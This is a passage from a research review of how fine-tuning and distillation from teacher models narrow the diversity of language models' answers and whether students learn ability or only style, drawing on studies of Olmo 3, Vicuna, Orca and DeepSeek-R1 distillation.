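Suppose the base model in our example gives each of its ten answers 10% of the time, and the tuned model says Spain or Mexico with equal probability. In three attempts, the tuned model gives 1.75 different correct answers on average and the base model 1.08. From the seventh attempt on, the base model has given more, and after 30 attempts it averages about 3.8 and the tuned model 2. Someone who asks once is better off with the tuned model, but a developer collecting training data might prefer the base model and a way to filter out its errors.

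Mathematics and programming show a similar reversal. A common score there is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks beat their base models at small $k$ but fall behind when $k$ is in the tens or hundreds. This can happen if training makes some problems easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and a tuned model always solves one and never the other. With one attempt at each problem, the tuned model averages 50% and the base model 10%. With 50 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both. The solutions lost in tuning were correct, which counts against the view that tuning removes only errors.

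However, pass@k can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers. The tuned model that names only Spain and Mexico has a perfect score, and would keep it if it named only Spain.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) counts different correct answers on 22 tasks that have many valid answers and can be checked by a program. Instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time. But when the prompt included examples, fewer than 30 of their 100 answers were valid and different from one another, so most of the valid answers were repeats. Measuring how much of this repetition comes from tuning still requires a comparison with the base model. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed errors from Olmo 3's answers but also reduced the variety among its correct ones.

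### Uncertainty about wording and meaning

Some of a base model's variety may be uncertainty about wording, which is neither error nor useful difference. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Tuning lowered the uncertainty per token in every case. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories, its uncertainty at each step was equivalent to choosing among 8.2 equally likely tokens before tuning and 3.1 after.

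A base model's longer answers usually had less uncertainty per token than its shorter ones, as would happen if the model began to repeat itself. Tuning shifted this relationship in the other direction in 11 of 12 comparisons, so longer answers were less likely to become predictable. For stories, the extra length after tuning sometimes made up for the lower uncertainty per token. Total uncertainty per story rose by 29% for Gemma 3 12B and hardly changed for Qwen3 8B, but fell by 64% for Llama.

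Cheng and colleagues also found that uncertainty per token predicted differences in meaning, measured by embeddings, about three times as strongly in tuned models as in base models. This suggests that much of the base models' uncertainty had little effect on the meaning of their output, which partly supports the view that the lost variety is mostly error.

It doesn't follow that tuned models express more varied meanings. Let $R$ be the uncertainty per token, in standard deviations from the average over all the models and prompts. Leaving aside the adjustment for length and other factors that affect both versions equally, the fitted score for diversity of meaning is

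$$0.69R \ \text{ for base models}, \qquad -0.33 + 2.01R \ \text{ for tuned models}$$

The tuned models score higher only when $R$ is above about 0.25, and tuning lowers $R$. At $R = -0.5$, the scores are −0.34 for base models and −1.33 for tuned ones. Because the relationship is stronger in tuned models, they also lose more variety of meaning when their uncertainty falls. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the lost variety was errors or good alternatives.

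### How much variety a request calls for

Whether a difference between answers is useful depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types. A factual question with one correct answer should always get that answer. A mathematics problem should get the same result each time, though perhaps by different methods. Requests for stories or opinions on a disputed moral question leave room for many answers.

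Jain and colleagues used LLM judges to decide whether two answers differed in the way that mattered for each type of request. On 105 pairs, the judges' decisions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of human raters, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. The researchers then sampled five answers to each of 344 requests.

At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.11 different answers to questions with a single correct answer, 1.40 to creative writing requests and 1.19 to requests for advice or opinions. A user would want the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, Claude Sonnet 4 varied about equally on facts and opinions, and Llama 3.1 8B varied more on opinions.

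Most of the factual questions came from a test designed to be hard for leading models, so guessing probably produced much of the variety in the answers. In one example, two answers named different winners of the same software award, so at least one was wrong. If tuning removed errors and kept useful variety, a finished assistant should vary most where many answers are good. GPT-4o did the opposite, but Jain and colleagues did not test its base model, so they can't say how much of this came from tuning.

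Another of their experiments is more favourable to the error view. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further preference training, the number of meaningfully different answers did not collapse and sometimes rose. But the model had already gone through post-training, which could have removed much of its variety.

They also asked GPT-4o for five different responses at once, instead of making the same request five times. The average number of different pieces of creative writing rose from 1.40 to 2.96, while the LLM judges' average quality rating hardly changed, from 4.78 to 4.70 out of 5. GPT-4o could therefore write other good pieces, but rarely did when asked for one at a time.

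## Where one open model family loses its diversity

Researchers can compare the training stages of the Olmo 3 family closely because its developers released the training data and a saved model for every stage. Karouzos and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through three lines of further training.

The first line leads to Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its training starts with SFT on text by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The second line leads to the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, through the same three stages but with SFT data from a wider mix of sources. The third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. There are 13 models in total: the base model, three versions each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models trained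 with different rewards.

Each model answered every request 16 times, across 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and most had 500 requests. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before scoring, so the results describe only final answers. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's mean embedding distance by 11%, which is small compared with the losses from training.

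### What each stage removed

The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's mean embedding distance. The rows for all tasks are averages from Karouzos and colleagues. The other rows average their results for the four tasks closest to everyday assistant use: general instructions from Alpaca, story prompts, contested questions from the PRISM dataset, and real users' requests from the WildBench dataset.

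| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, four everyday tasks | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39% |
| Instruct, four everyday tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33% |
| RL-Zero, four everyday tasks | none | none | −10 | 90% |

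Across all 15 tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came during DPO. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They think that two related teachers gave a narrow range of answers and that Think learned that range during SFT, leaving little diversity for DPO to remove. DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity in Think (11%) than in Instruct (37%).

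On the four everyday tasks, the two lines look much more alike. Both lost more than half their diversity during SFT and little during DPO. Instruct's large DPO losses came from other tasks, such as predicting a program's output (63%), summarizing CNN and Daily Mail news articles (53%) and answering TruthfulQA questions (48%).

The training data may explain why. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among Instruct's teachers, but according to *Olmo 3*, the developers replaced the older models' answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. DeepSeek R1 wrote Think's answers to requests from real conversations. Instruct and Think each seem to have learned ordinary chat mainly from one teacher, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether several teachers would have helped.

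RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but it also stayed much closer to the base model in quality. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 93% for Think. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

One RL-Zero model, the version trained on general rewards, did become a better assistant. The judge preferred it to the base model on 77% of the Alpaca requests. The mean distance between its answers to these requests fell from 0.319 to 0.155, close to Think's 0.146, although it had no SFT on a teacher's text. However, the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 for both models. The base model's answers were far apart on average but amounted to only about two different answers, as might happen if it answered the request some of the time and went off topic the rest.

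### More varied wording, more similar meaning

The average Vendi score over the 15 tasks fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Sixteen answers from a finished model were therefore about as varied as two unrelated ones. Yet Think's wording became more varied on ten of the 15 tasks, as measured by EAD. This can happen when a model repeats an idea in different words, since EAD counts paraphrases as different.

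Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating itself, since EAD also penalizes phrases that repeat within an answer and base models often get stuck in repetition at low temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the base model's EAD score for stories from 0.23 to 0.36. Think's score of 0.80 is still far higher, so reduced repetition probably explains only some of the difference. Meanwhile, the Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

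On PRISM's contested questions, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, but Instruct's no longer did. Instruct may therefore have lost some of its range of positions as well as of content.

### Switching off the reasoning

Think might give similar answers because it reasons before answering. Sixteen chains of reasoning could start differently and all end with the safest choice. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each of Think's replies with an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately.

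Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their detailed results show that it did for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose for both sets of news summaries. However, the Reddit summaries got worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the regained variety probably came from poor summaries.

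On the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 with or without reasoning. This suggests that training had changed which answers the model was likely to give, and that these were the same whether or not it reasoned first. The format could still have had some effect, because this test presumably kept the chat template, and Yun and colleagues found that variety returned when they removed it.

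### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A program can check the answers for six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could estimate how much of the lost variety was error. They calculated the mean distance over all 16 answers, $D_a$, and over the correct answers alone, $D_c$. If training removed only errors, $D_a$ would fall but $D_c$ would not. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

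$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

On GSM8K, $D_a$ fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a loss of 0.121. $D_c$ fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a loss of 0.085. So about 70% of the loss remains after excluding incorrect answers.

The researchers put the share of real narrowing at 83% for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a word limit. They give 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and under 10% for HumanEval. They conclude that post-training both removes errors and narrows the range of correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task.

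The highest and lowest figures are less certain than they look. IFEval checks only whether an answer follows the instructions, so a rambling answer of the right length can count as correct. Some of the 83% may therefore be variety of little value. On HumanEval, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) with 16 attempts at each, and $D_c$ requires at least two correct answers to the same problem. The base model's figure therefore comes from a few problems, probably easy ones, while the tuned models' figures cover nearly the whole test.

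The 38% for MBPP is also doubtful. The study's average distances give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, and the figures perhaps differ because the researchers calculated the share problem by problem. Another measure compares the structure of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). From the base model to Think, this measure fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval, so a substantial part of the loss on MBPP was probably real narrowing.

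No program can make this split for stories or opinions. The judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. Shypula and colleagues' measure counts only differences between good answers, so it would give a better estimate of how much.

### The cost when sampling many answers

Less variety among correct answers can matter even in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough, because people often get better results by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This method is called majority voting. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. One attempt will usually be wrong, but the most common of 16 answers will usually be right. If the model always gave the same answer, more attempts wouldn't help.

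On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, and Think's by 0.4 percentage points. Much of this difference arises because Think started at 93%, and no model found the right answer to more than 97% of the problems in 16 attempts.

Karouzos and colleagues also compare two models that both solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for Think with its reasoning switched off and by 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied. This is a fairer comparison, but the RL-Zero model still had more to gain from voting, because it produced a correct answer at least once for 79% of the problems, compared with 68% for Think.

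The researchers argue that varied correct solutions make voting more useful. The connection is probably indirect, because voting counts only final answers, so two different derivations of 12 count the same as two identical ones. Voting works when a model's wrong answers are scattered, and models with varied solutions may also make more varied mistakes.

Variety can also help programmers, who can run several programs and keep one that works. On HumanEval, Think was ahead of Instruct with one attempt per problem (88% against 81%) but behind with 16 attempts (96% against 98%).

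On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a loss of diversity amplifies the error when a model's most frequent answer is wrong. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so a loss of diversity can't be the main reason.

### How much the training data explains

Karouzos and colleagues compared models that the Allen Institute for AI had already built, rather than varying the training data themselves, and the models' data differed in more than the number of teachers. Two large collections of real conversations make up about 14% of Instruct's SFT data but only 4% of Think's, which is mostly reasoning about mathematics, science and code. Instruct's data leaves out the reasoning and includes more than 200,000 examples of tool use. Any of these differences could affect diversity.

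The developers also started Instruct's SFT from the version of Think that had finished SFT, rather than from the base model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of training. The first round reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%.

That increase is some of the study's best evidence that training text affects diversity, because the same model became more varied on 13 of 15 tasks after training on different text. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%, but its correct solutions also became more varied, so added errors can't explain the whole increase. Still, further training on almost any new text might have increased variety by weakening the habits the model learned in the first round.

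The developers also trained an early version of Instruct without the Think stage. *Olmo 3* reports that it averaged 44.5 on benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for the version that started from Think, but doesn't report how diverse its responses were. Measuring that would help show whether Instruct's data preserves a base model's variety or only restores some of it after a larger loss.

Think and Instruct kept similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far. They advise developers to use more teachers, but warn that this may not raise the final level. The final levels could be similar because the two models share a base model, because Qwen3 32B wrote many of the preferred answers in both lines' preference data, or because Instruct was built from Think.

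These results are compatible with the view of Fortier and colleagues that the convergence seen after SFT is already latent in the base model. The comparison with the base model shows that SFT greatly reduces variety, but it doesn't show where the model's favourite answers came from. If pretraining had fixed those favourites, SFT could bring them out whoever wrote the training text, and Think and Instruct would end up with similar diversity on everyday tasks, as they did. It is harder to explain on this view why Instruct kept much more diversity than Think on summaries and TruthfulQA after SFT.

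The base model had already learned from other models' writing. The last part of its pretraining included Tülu 3 conversations and reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The baseline for all these losses may therefore be lower than for a model trained only on human text.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary only who wrote the training answers. It would start with one base model trained only on text from before November 2022, with no instruction data. Schaffelder and Gatt came closest to this design, but their student models had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training.

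Copies of the base model would train on the same requests, but each copy's answers would come from a different source: many people, one teacher, or several teachers that each answered a share of the requests. Every set would have the same number of answers per request, with similar length and quality. The teachers would generate text at a temperature of 1 with no top-p, so that sampling settings didn't narrow their text. The experiment would also need several one-teacher groups, each with a different teacher, because a single teacher might be unusually repetitive. Repeating each training run would show how much results vary by chance.

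The researchers would then put new requests to each student at least 50 times, and have raters judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Next they would give every student the same preference training and repeat the test. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the narrowing | After SFT | After the same preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | Students trained on people's answers are the most varied, and one-teacher students the least | The groups still differ |
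| Pretraining | All groups narrow to a similar level and share favourite answers | The same favourites remain |
| Preference training | All groups keep most of the base model's variety | All groups narrow sharply |
| Removal of errors | Variety falls overall, but not among good answers | Variety among good answers still doesn't fall |

More than one cause is probably at work, so the size of each effect matters. If $D$ is the mean distance between good answers after SFT, the share of a one-teacher student's loss that comes from the teacher's text is

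$$s = \frac{D_{\text{people}} - D_{\text{one teacher}}}{D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{one teacher}}}$$

Suppose the distance is 0.50 for the base model, 0.35 for the student trained on people's answers and 0.20 for the one-teacher student. Then $s$ is 0.5, so half the loss comes from the teacher's text and half would have happened with human text too. If the gap between the two students closed during preference training, the choice of teacher would matter little for how varied the finished assistant's answers are.

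The base model's score depends on the prompt, so the experiment should test it with both the plain and the assistant-like openings that Fortier and colleagues used. If the assistant-like opening alone made the base model as repetitive as the students, that would be strong evidence that the repetition comes from pretraining.

The human answers would be the hardest part to get, since crowd workers may now submit text written by a language model. Researchers could use old online writing instead. Each Reddit story prompt in Peeperkorn and colleagues' study came with 50 stories by people, from which researchers could select those posted before ChatGPT's release. Old forum threads might supply advice and opinions. People on forums don't write like assistants, so the teachers would need instructions to write like forum users.

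## Whether a student learns ability or only style

If the variety a student loses is mostly error, training on a teacher's text should make it better at its tasks. An influential 2023 study found that students mostly improved in style instead. A student that copies only its teacher's style becomes more uniform and gains little ability. Later students did gain ability, especially in mathematics and programming, by training on a different kind of text.

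### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on ChatGPT's answers. Their data combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. They varied the amount of text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

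About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because this figure includes ties, a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would also have scored 70% if the workers had called 40% of the comparisons ties. Larger students got better ratings, but adding more training text soon stopped helping.

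On tests with known answers, however, the students did no better than their base models. These tests were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). More training text sometimes made the students worse. The crowd workers didn't see the weak programming because the researchers had left out coding requests, which the workers couldn't reliably judge.

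The researchers also made a targeted dataset by giving ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions and having it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly.

| Training text | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT dialogue | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

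ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Six thousand questions can't cover many of the facts in the test, so the students probably learned mostly to give short answers from what they already knew.

The fall from 17 to 10 looks less alarming for the same reason. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly. A student that has learned to reply in full sentences could name the right singer and still get no credit. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training text and the tests, so the fall doesn't show that the model lost the ability to answer 7% of the questions.

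To see what the students had learned, the researchers compared their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own, which gave a rough upper limit on how similar a student's answers could become.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
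| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last row gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have that tone. Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens. After 150 million, the student's use of lists matched ChatGPT's almost as often as two ChatGPT answers matched each other. This is good evidence that training on a teacher's text makes models' answers more similar, at least in form.

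A student can match the form of ChatGPT's answer but get the content wrong. In one example, both models were asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, and both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the differences the student listed were wrong.

### Why copying might teach a model to guess

Gudibande and colleagues explain these results with a view they share with John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI. In this view, a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use that knowledge. Imitating a model with more knowledge can then do harm, because it trains the student to make claims that its own knowledge doesn't support.

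Suppose a student model can only narrow down who sang a song to ten singers. Its teacher's answers name the right singer for this song and thousands of others, and never include "I'm not sure", so the student lowers its loss by always naming someone. On a similar new song, it will be right about one time in ten, and its wrong answers will sound as confident as the teacher's right ones.

This would explain the students' confident mistakes, but not their lower score on Natural Questions. A wrong guess and an admission of ignorance both score zero on that test, so guessing more often can't lower the score. The researchers also didn't test the mechanism directly, for example by training one student only on facts it already knew and another only on facts it didn't.

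LIMA, a study by Zhou and colleagues, made a related claim the same month. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use when talking with people. The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them written by people. Human judges found its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

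The two studies' findings are consistent. If fine-tuning mainly selects a style, a thousand examples may be enough to teach it, and a hundred thousand won't add much knowledge. But LIMA's main evidence came from preference ratings, and Gudibande and colleagues' student models did well on that kind of test despite their mistakes.

### Why Vicuna's knowledge score rose

The Vicuna team reported a different result from similar data. In a later comparison, training LLaMA 7B on all of the team's ShareGPT conversations raised its MMLU score from about 35% to 47%, and training on smaller selections raised it less. Gudibande and colleagues found no gain on the same test, so the choice of test can't explain the disagreement.

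The amount of text might explain the difference in results. Vicuna's full set had about 370 million tokens, more than twice the largest set in the Berkeley study. The training details and data mixtures also differed, since Gudibande and colleagues added answers from two other sources. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

A higher MMLU score also needn't mean that a student has gained new knowledge. A base model may have stored the fact that a river is in Peru but fail to choose option C when that option is "Peru". Practice at answering questions could fix that, which would fit the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. To check whether a student has gained new knowledge, researchers could test it on facts that appear in ChatGPT's answers but that the base model can't produce under any prompt.

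### Teaching with explanations

Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers described in June 2023, was an early response to the charge that students learn only style. The researchers argued that a short answer gives a student too little to learn from, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step. They trained Orca on about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4.

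Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and about as high as ChatGPT. This was strong evidence that imitation can transfer more than style. But the explanations in Orca's training data were only one of several differences between it and the Berkeley student models. Orca also had far more training examples, and its requests came from FLAN, whose tasks look much more like test questions than ordinary chats do.

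Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, provides a narrower comparison. Its developers included model-written examples for mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. Without the mathematics data, the SFT model scored considerably lower in mathematics, which agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' success with targeted data. The finished Tülu 3 models also went through DPO and reinforcement learning, so their final scores don't measure imitation alone.

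### Students trained on long reasoning

The clearest gains came when teachers began to write out long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a teacher that learned through reinforcement learning to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek used this teacher to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them, without using reinforcement learning on the students. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

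| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Each AIME problem has one numerical answer, and an authoritative tone doesn't earn points, so the students had learned more than style. The 32-billion-parameter student also did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

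The gains were uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and programming. A small model can apparently learn to work through competition math problems without having a larger model's breadth.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter student and got 52.3% on AIME 2024, give or take about 6 points, which is consistent with DeepSeek's figure. On AIME 2025 the student got 39.0%. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so it's hard to tell whether the newer problems were harder or the model had been trained on some of the older ones.

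In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built an open dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B. In their own tests, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

By January 2026, Yan, Liu and colleagues had gone further with a still smaller model. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 448,000 examples from GPT-OSS-120B. Its score rose from 47.4% to 83.3% on AIME 2025 and from 35.1% to 67.5% on a version of LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on stored knowledge, it rose only from 62.5% to 68.4%.

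That means training removed about 68% of the student's failures on AIME, half of those in programming and 16% of those in science. The student gained much more where it could work out an answer than where it had to remember one, which fits part of the 2023 argument. The science test may also contain questions that the teacher couldn't answer, which would also limit the gain.

### What changed after 2023

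The newer students started from better base models, trained on more text and learned from worked reasoning. Their developers often checked the answers as well. Developers usually made these changes together, but a few experiments isolate some of them.

The evidence that a student learns ability is strongest for training on worked reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared ways of training Llama 3.2 3B. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored 0.8% without this training, 3.4% after training on questions with bare answers, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On the harder problems in the MATH test, it scored 11.3% after training on bare answers and only 12.1% to 16.3% after training on reasoning.

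The starting score of 0.8% exaggerates the gain. Yun and colleagues measured 26% on grade-school problems for a Llama base model of the same size, so a model that scores almost zero may be able to solve many problems under another prompt. Even so, training on reasoning text raised the student's score to about twice that 26%, whereas training it to answer immediately left its score near zero.

Long reasoning matters too. Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, beginning with phrases such as "but wait". This shortened the average reasoning from about 11,600 tokens to 300, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The cut removed so much text that the result can't show whether the reconsidering itself was important. When they instead kept only examples with short reasoning, the score fell to 34.2, although this also left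 fewer examples.

At that average length, the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples contain roughly 14 billion tokens, over 90 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that broadly matching ChatGPT would take far more imitation data or a better base model. Developers later used both, so their successes don't refute that prediction.

Checking the answers seems to have mattered less. Guha and colleagues tried several filters, including one that kept only answers that repeated attempts agreed on, and none clearly beat training on everything. In an earlier version of their dataset, removing answers that failed a check lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. A long solution may contain useful steps even if its final answer is wrong, and filtering tends to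 remove the hardest problems.

The base model's contribution is harder to isolate. DeepSeek's Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students had similar scores, but both started from models released in 2024. A more informative experiment would train the original LLaMA on QwQ's reasoning and a recent base model on the 2023 chat data. If the old model still failed at mathematics, better pretraining would have to be a large part of the explanation.

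### New ability or existing ability

A student may solve problems more often without learning to solve any that it couldn't solve before. Suppose a base model finds the right method for a problem in one attempt out of 20. Training it to use that method every time raises its score on the problem from 5% to 100% without teaching it a new method.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested this idea with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. Across all 27 combinations of training route, model size and test, the trained student's success rate on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in many attempts before distillation. This suggests that much of the gain came from making existing successes more reliable. Plain imitation is different because the teacher's finished text could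 show the student a step it would never have produced itself.

Changing a model's style can also improve its answers, which makes style and ability harder to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that restyles a model's answers and added it to a base model. The model began to work step by step, opening a solution with "To find" instead of stating an answer at once, and this structure helped it give correct answers more consistently. In mathematics, writing out the steps is partly style, but it also gives the model intermediate results to use.

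The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test partly because its supporters had not defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* restates the hypothesis in terms of program length. Roughly, if a short program can get a strong result from a pretrained model, the model already contains most of what the task needs. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, post-trained models needed far shorter programs than their base models to reach the same performance. So post-training can make an ability much easier to use even if pretraining supplied most of it.

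However, post-training can change more than the format of answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that models could still represent information about a text internally while becoming worse at using it to answer a question. The change involved weights in early layers as well as the last steps that turn a result into words. The study concludes that the hypothesis holds for how models represent the text, but not for the model as a whole.

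*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) renews the charge of mimicry, this time for reasoning models. It argues that students copy a teacher's long reasoning without learning when a problem calls for it. The first phrase in the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who forgets how to walk while trying to copy the way people walk in Handan. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from. This is good evidence that they copied length they didn't need, but a student can use more tokens per correct answer and still solve more problems than the model it started from.

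Students' ability can also be fragile. Guha and colleagues gave student reasoning models simple puzzles and varied details that didn't change the method of solution. One 32-billion-parameter student solved two versions of a puzzle on nearly every attempt, but another version on almost none. It had clearly learned more than style, but it hadn't learned to apply the method reliably.

### What survives for ordinary chat data

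The reasoning results overturn the broad claim that imitation can't teach problem solving, but they provide less evidence about whether a student learns much from ordinary conversations. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitating a model on one kind of task worked much better than imitating it across all its uses. Reasoning datasets consist mainly of mathematics, science and code, so training on them looks like a much larger version of the single-task experiment.

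*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a small study, used text closer to everyday assistant work. It trained students with under a billion parameters to summarize and classify 401 articles. The teachers were a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model, both with 8 billion parameters. The reasoning model's student scored 18.7 points higher on summaries than the untrained model, while the chat model's student gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. So training on a teacher's text can improve performance on an ordinary writing task, but clean answers from a competent chat model may add almost nothing.

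Training can also weaken abilities and habits that the new text doesn't exercise. The 2023 students became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT's refusals. Guha and colleagues' students became more likely to answer harmful requests, because their reasoning data included no safety examples. The share of these requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 14.5% for the original Qwen model to 55.5% for the final student. Olmo 3 Think likewise got worse at grade-school mathematics after further training on Instruct's data.

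The narrower form of the 2023 claim, that a student improves mainly at what its training text lets it practise, therefore still seems right. A few thousand chats can give a student its teacher's format and tone but can't be expected to supply the teacher's knowledge. Vicuna's higher MMLU score is the main evidence that a large amount of chat can teach more than format and tone. Repeating that comparison with a recent base model, and with questions that separate knowledge from test-taking skill, would show how much more.

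### Whether the teacher sets a ceiling

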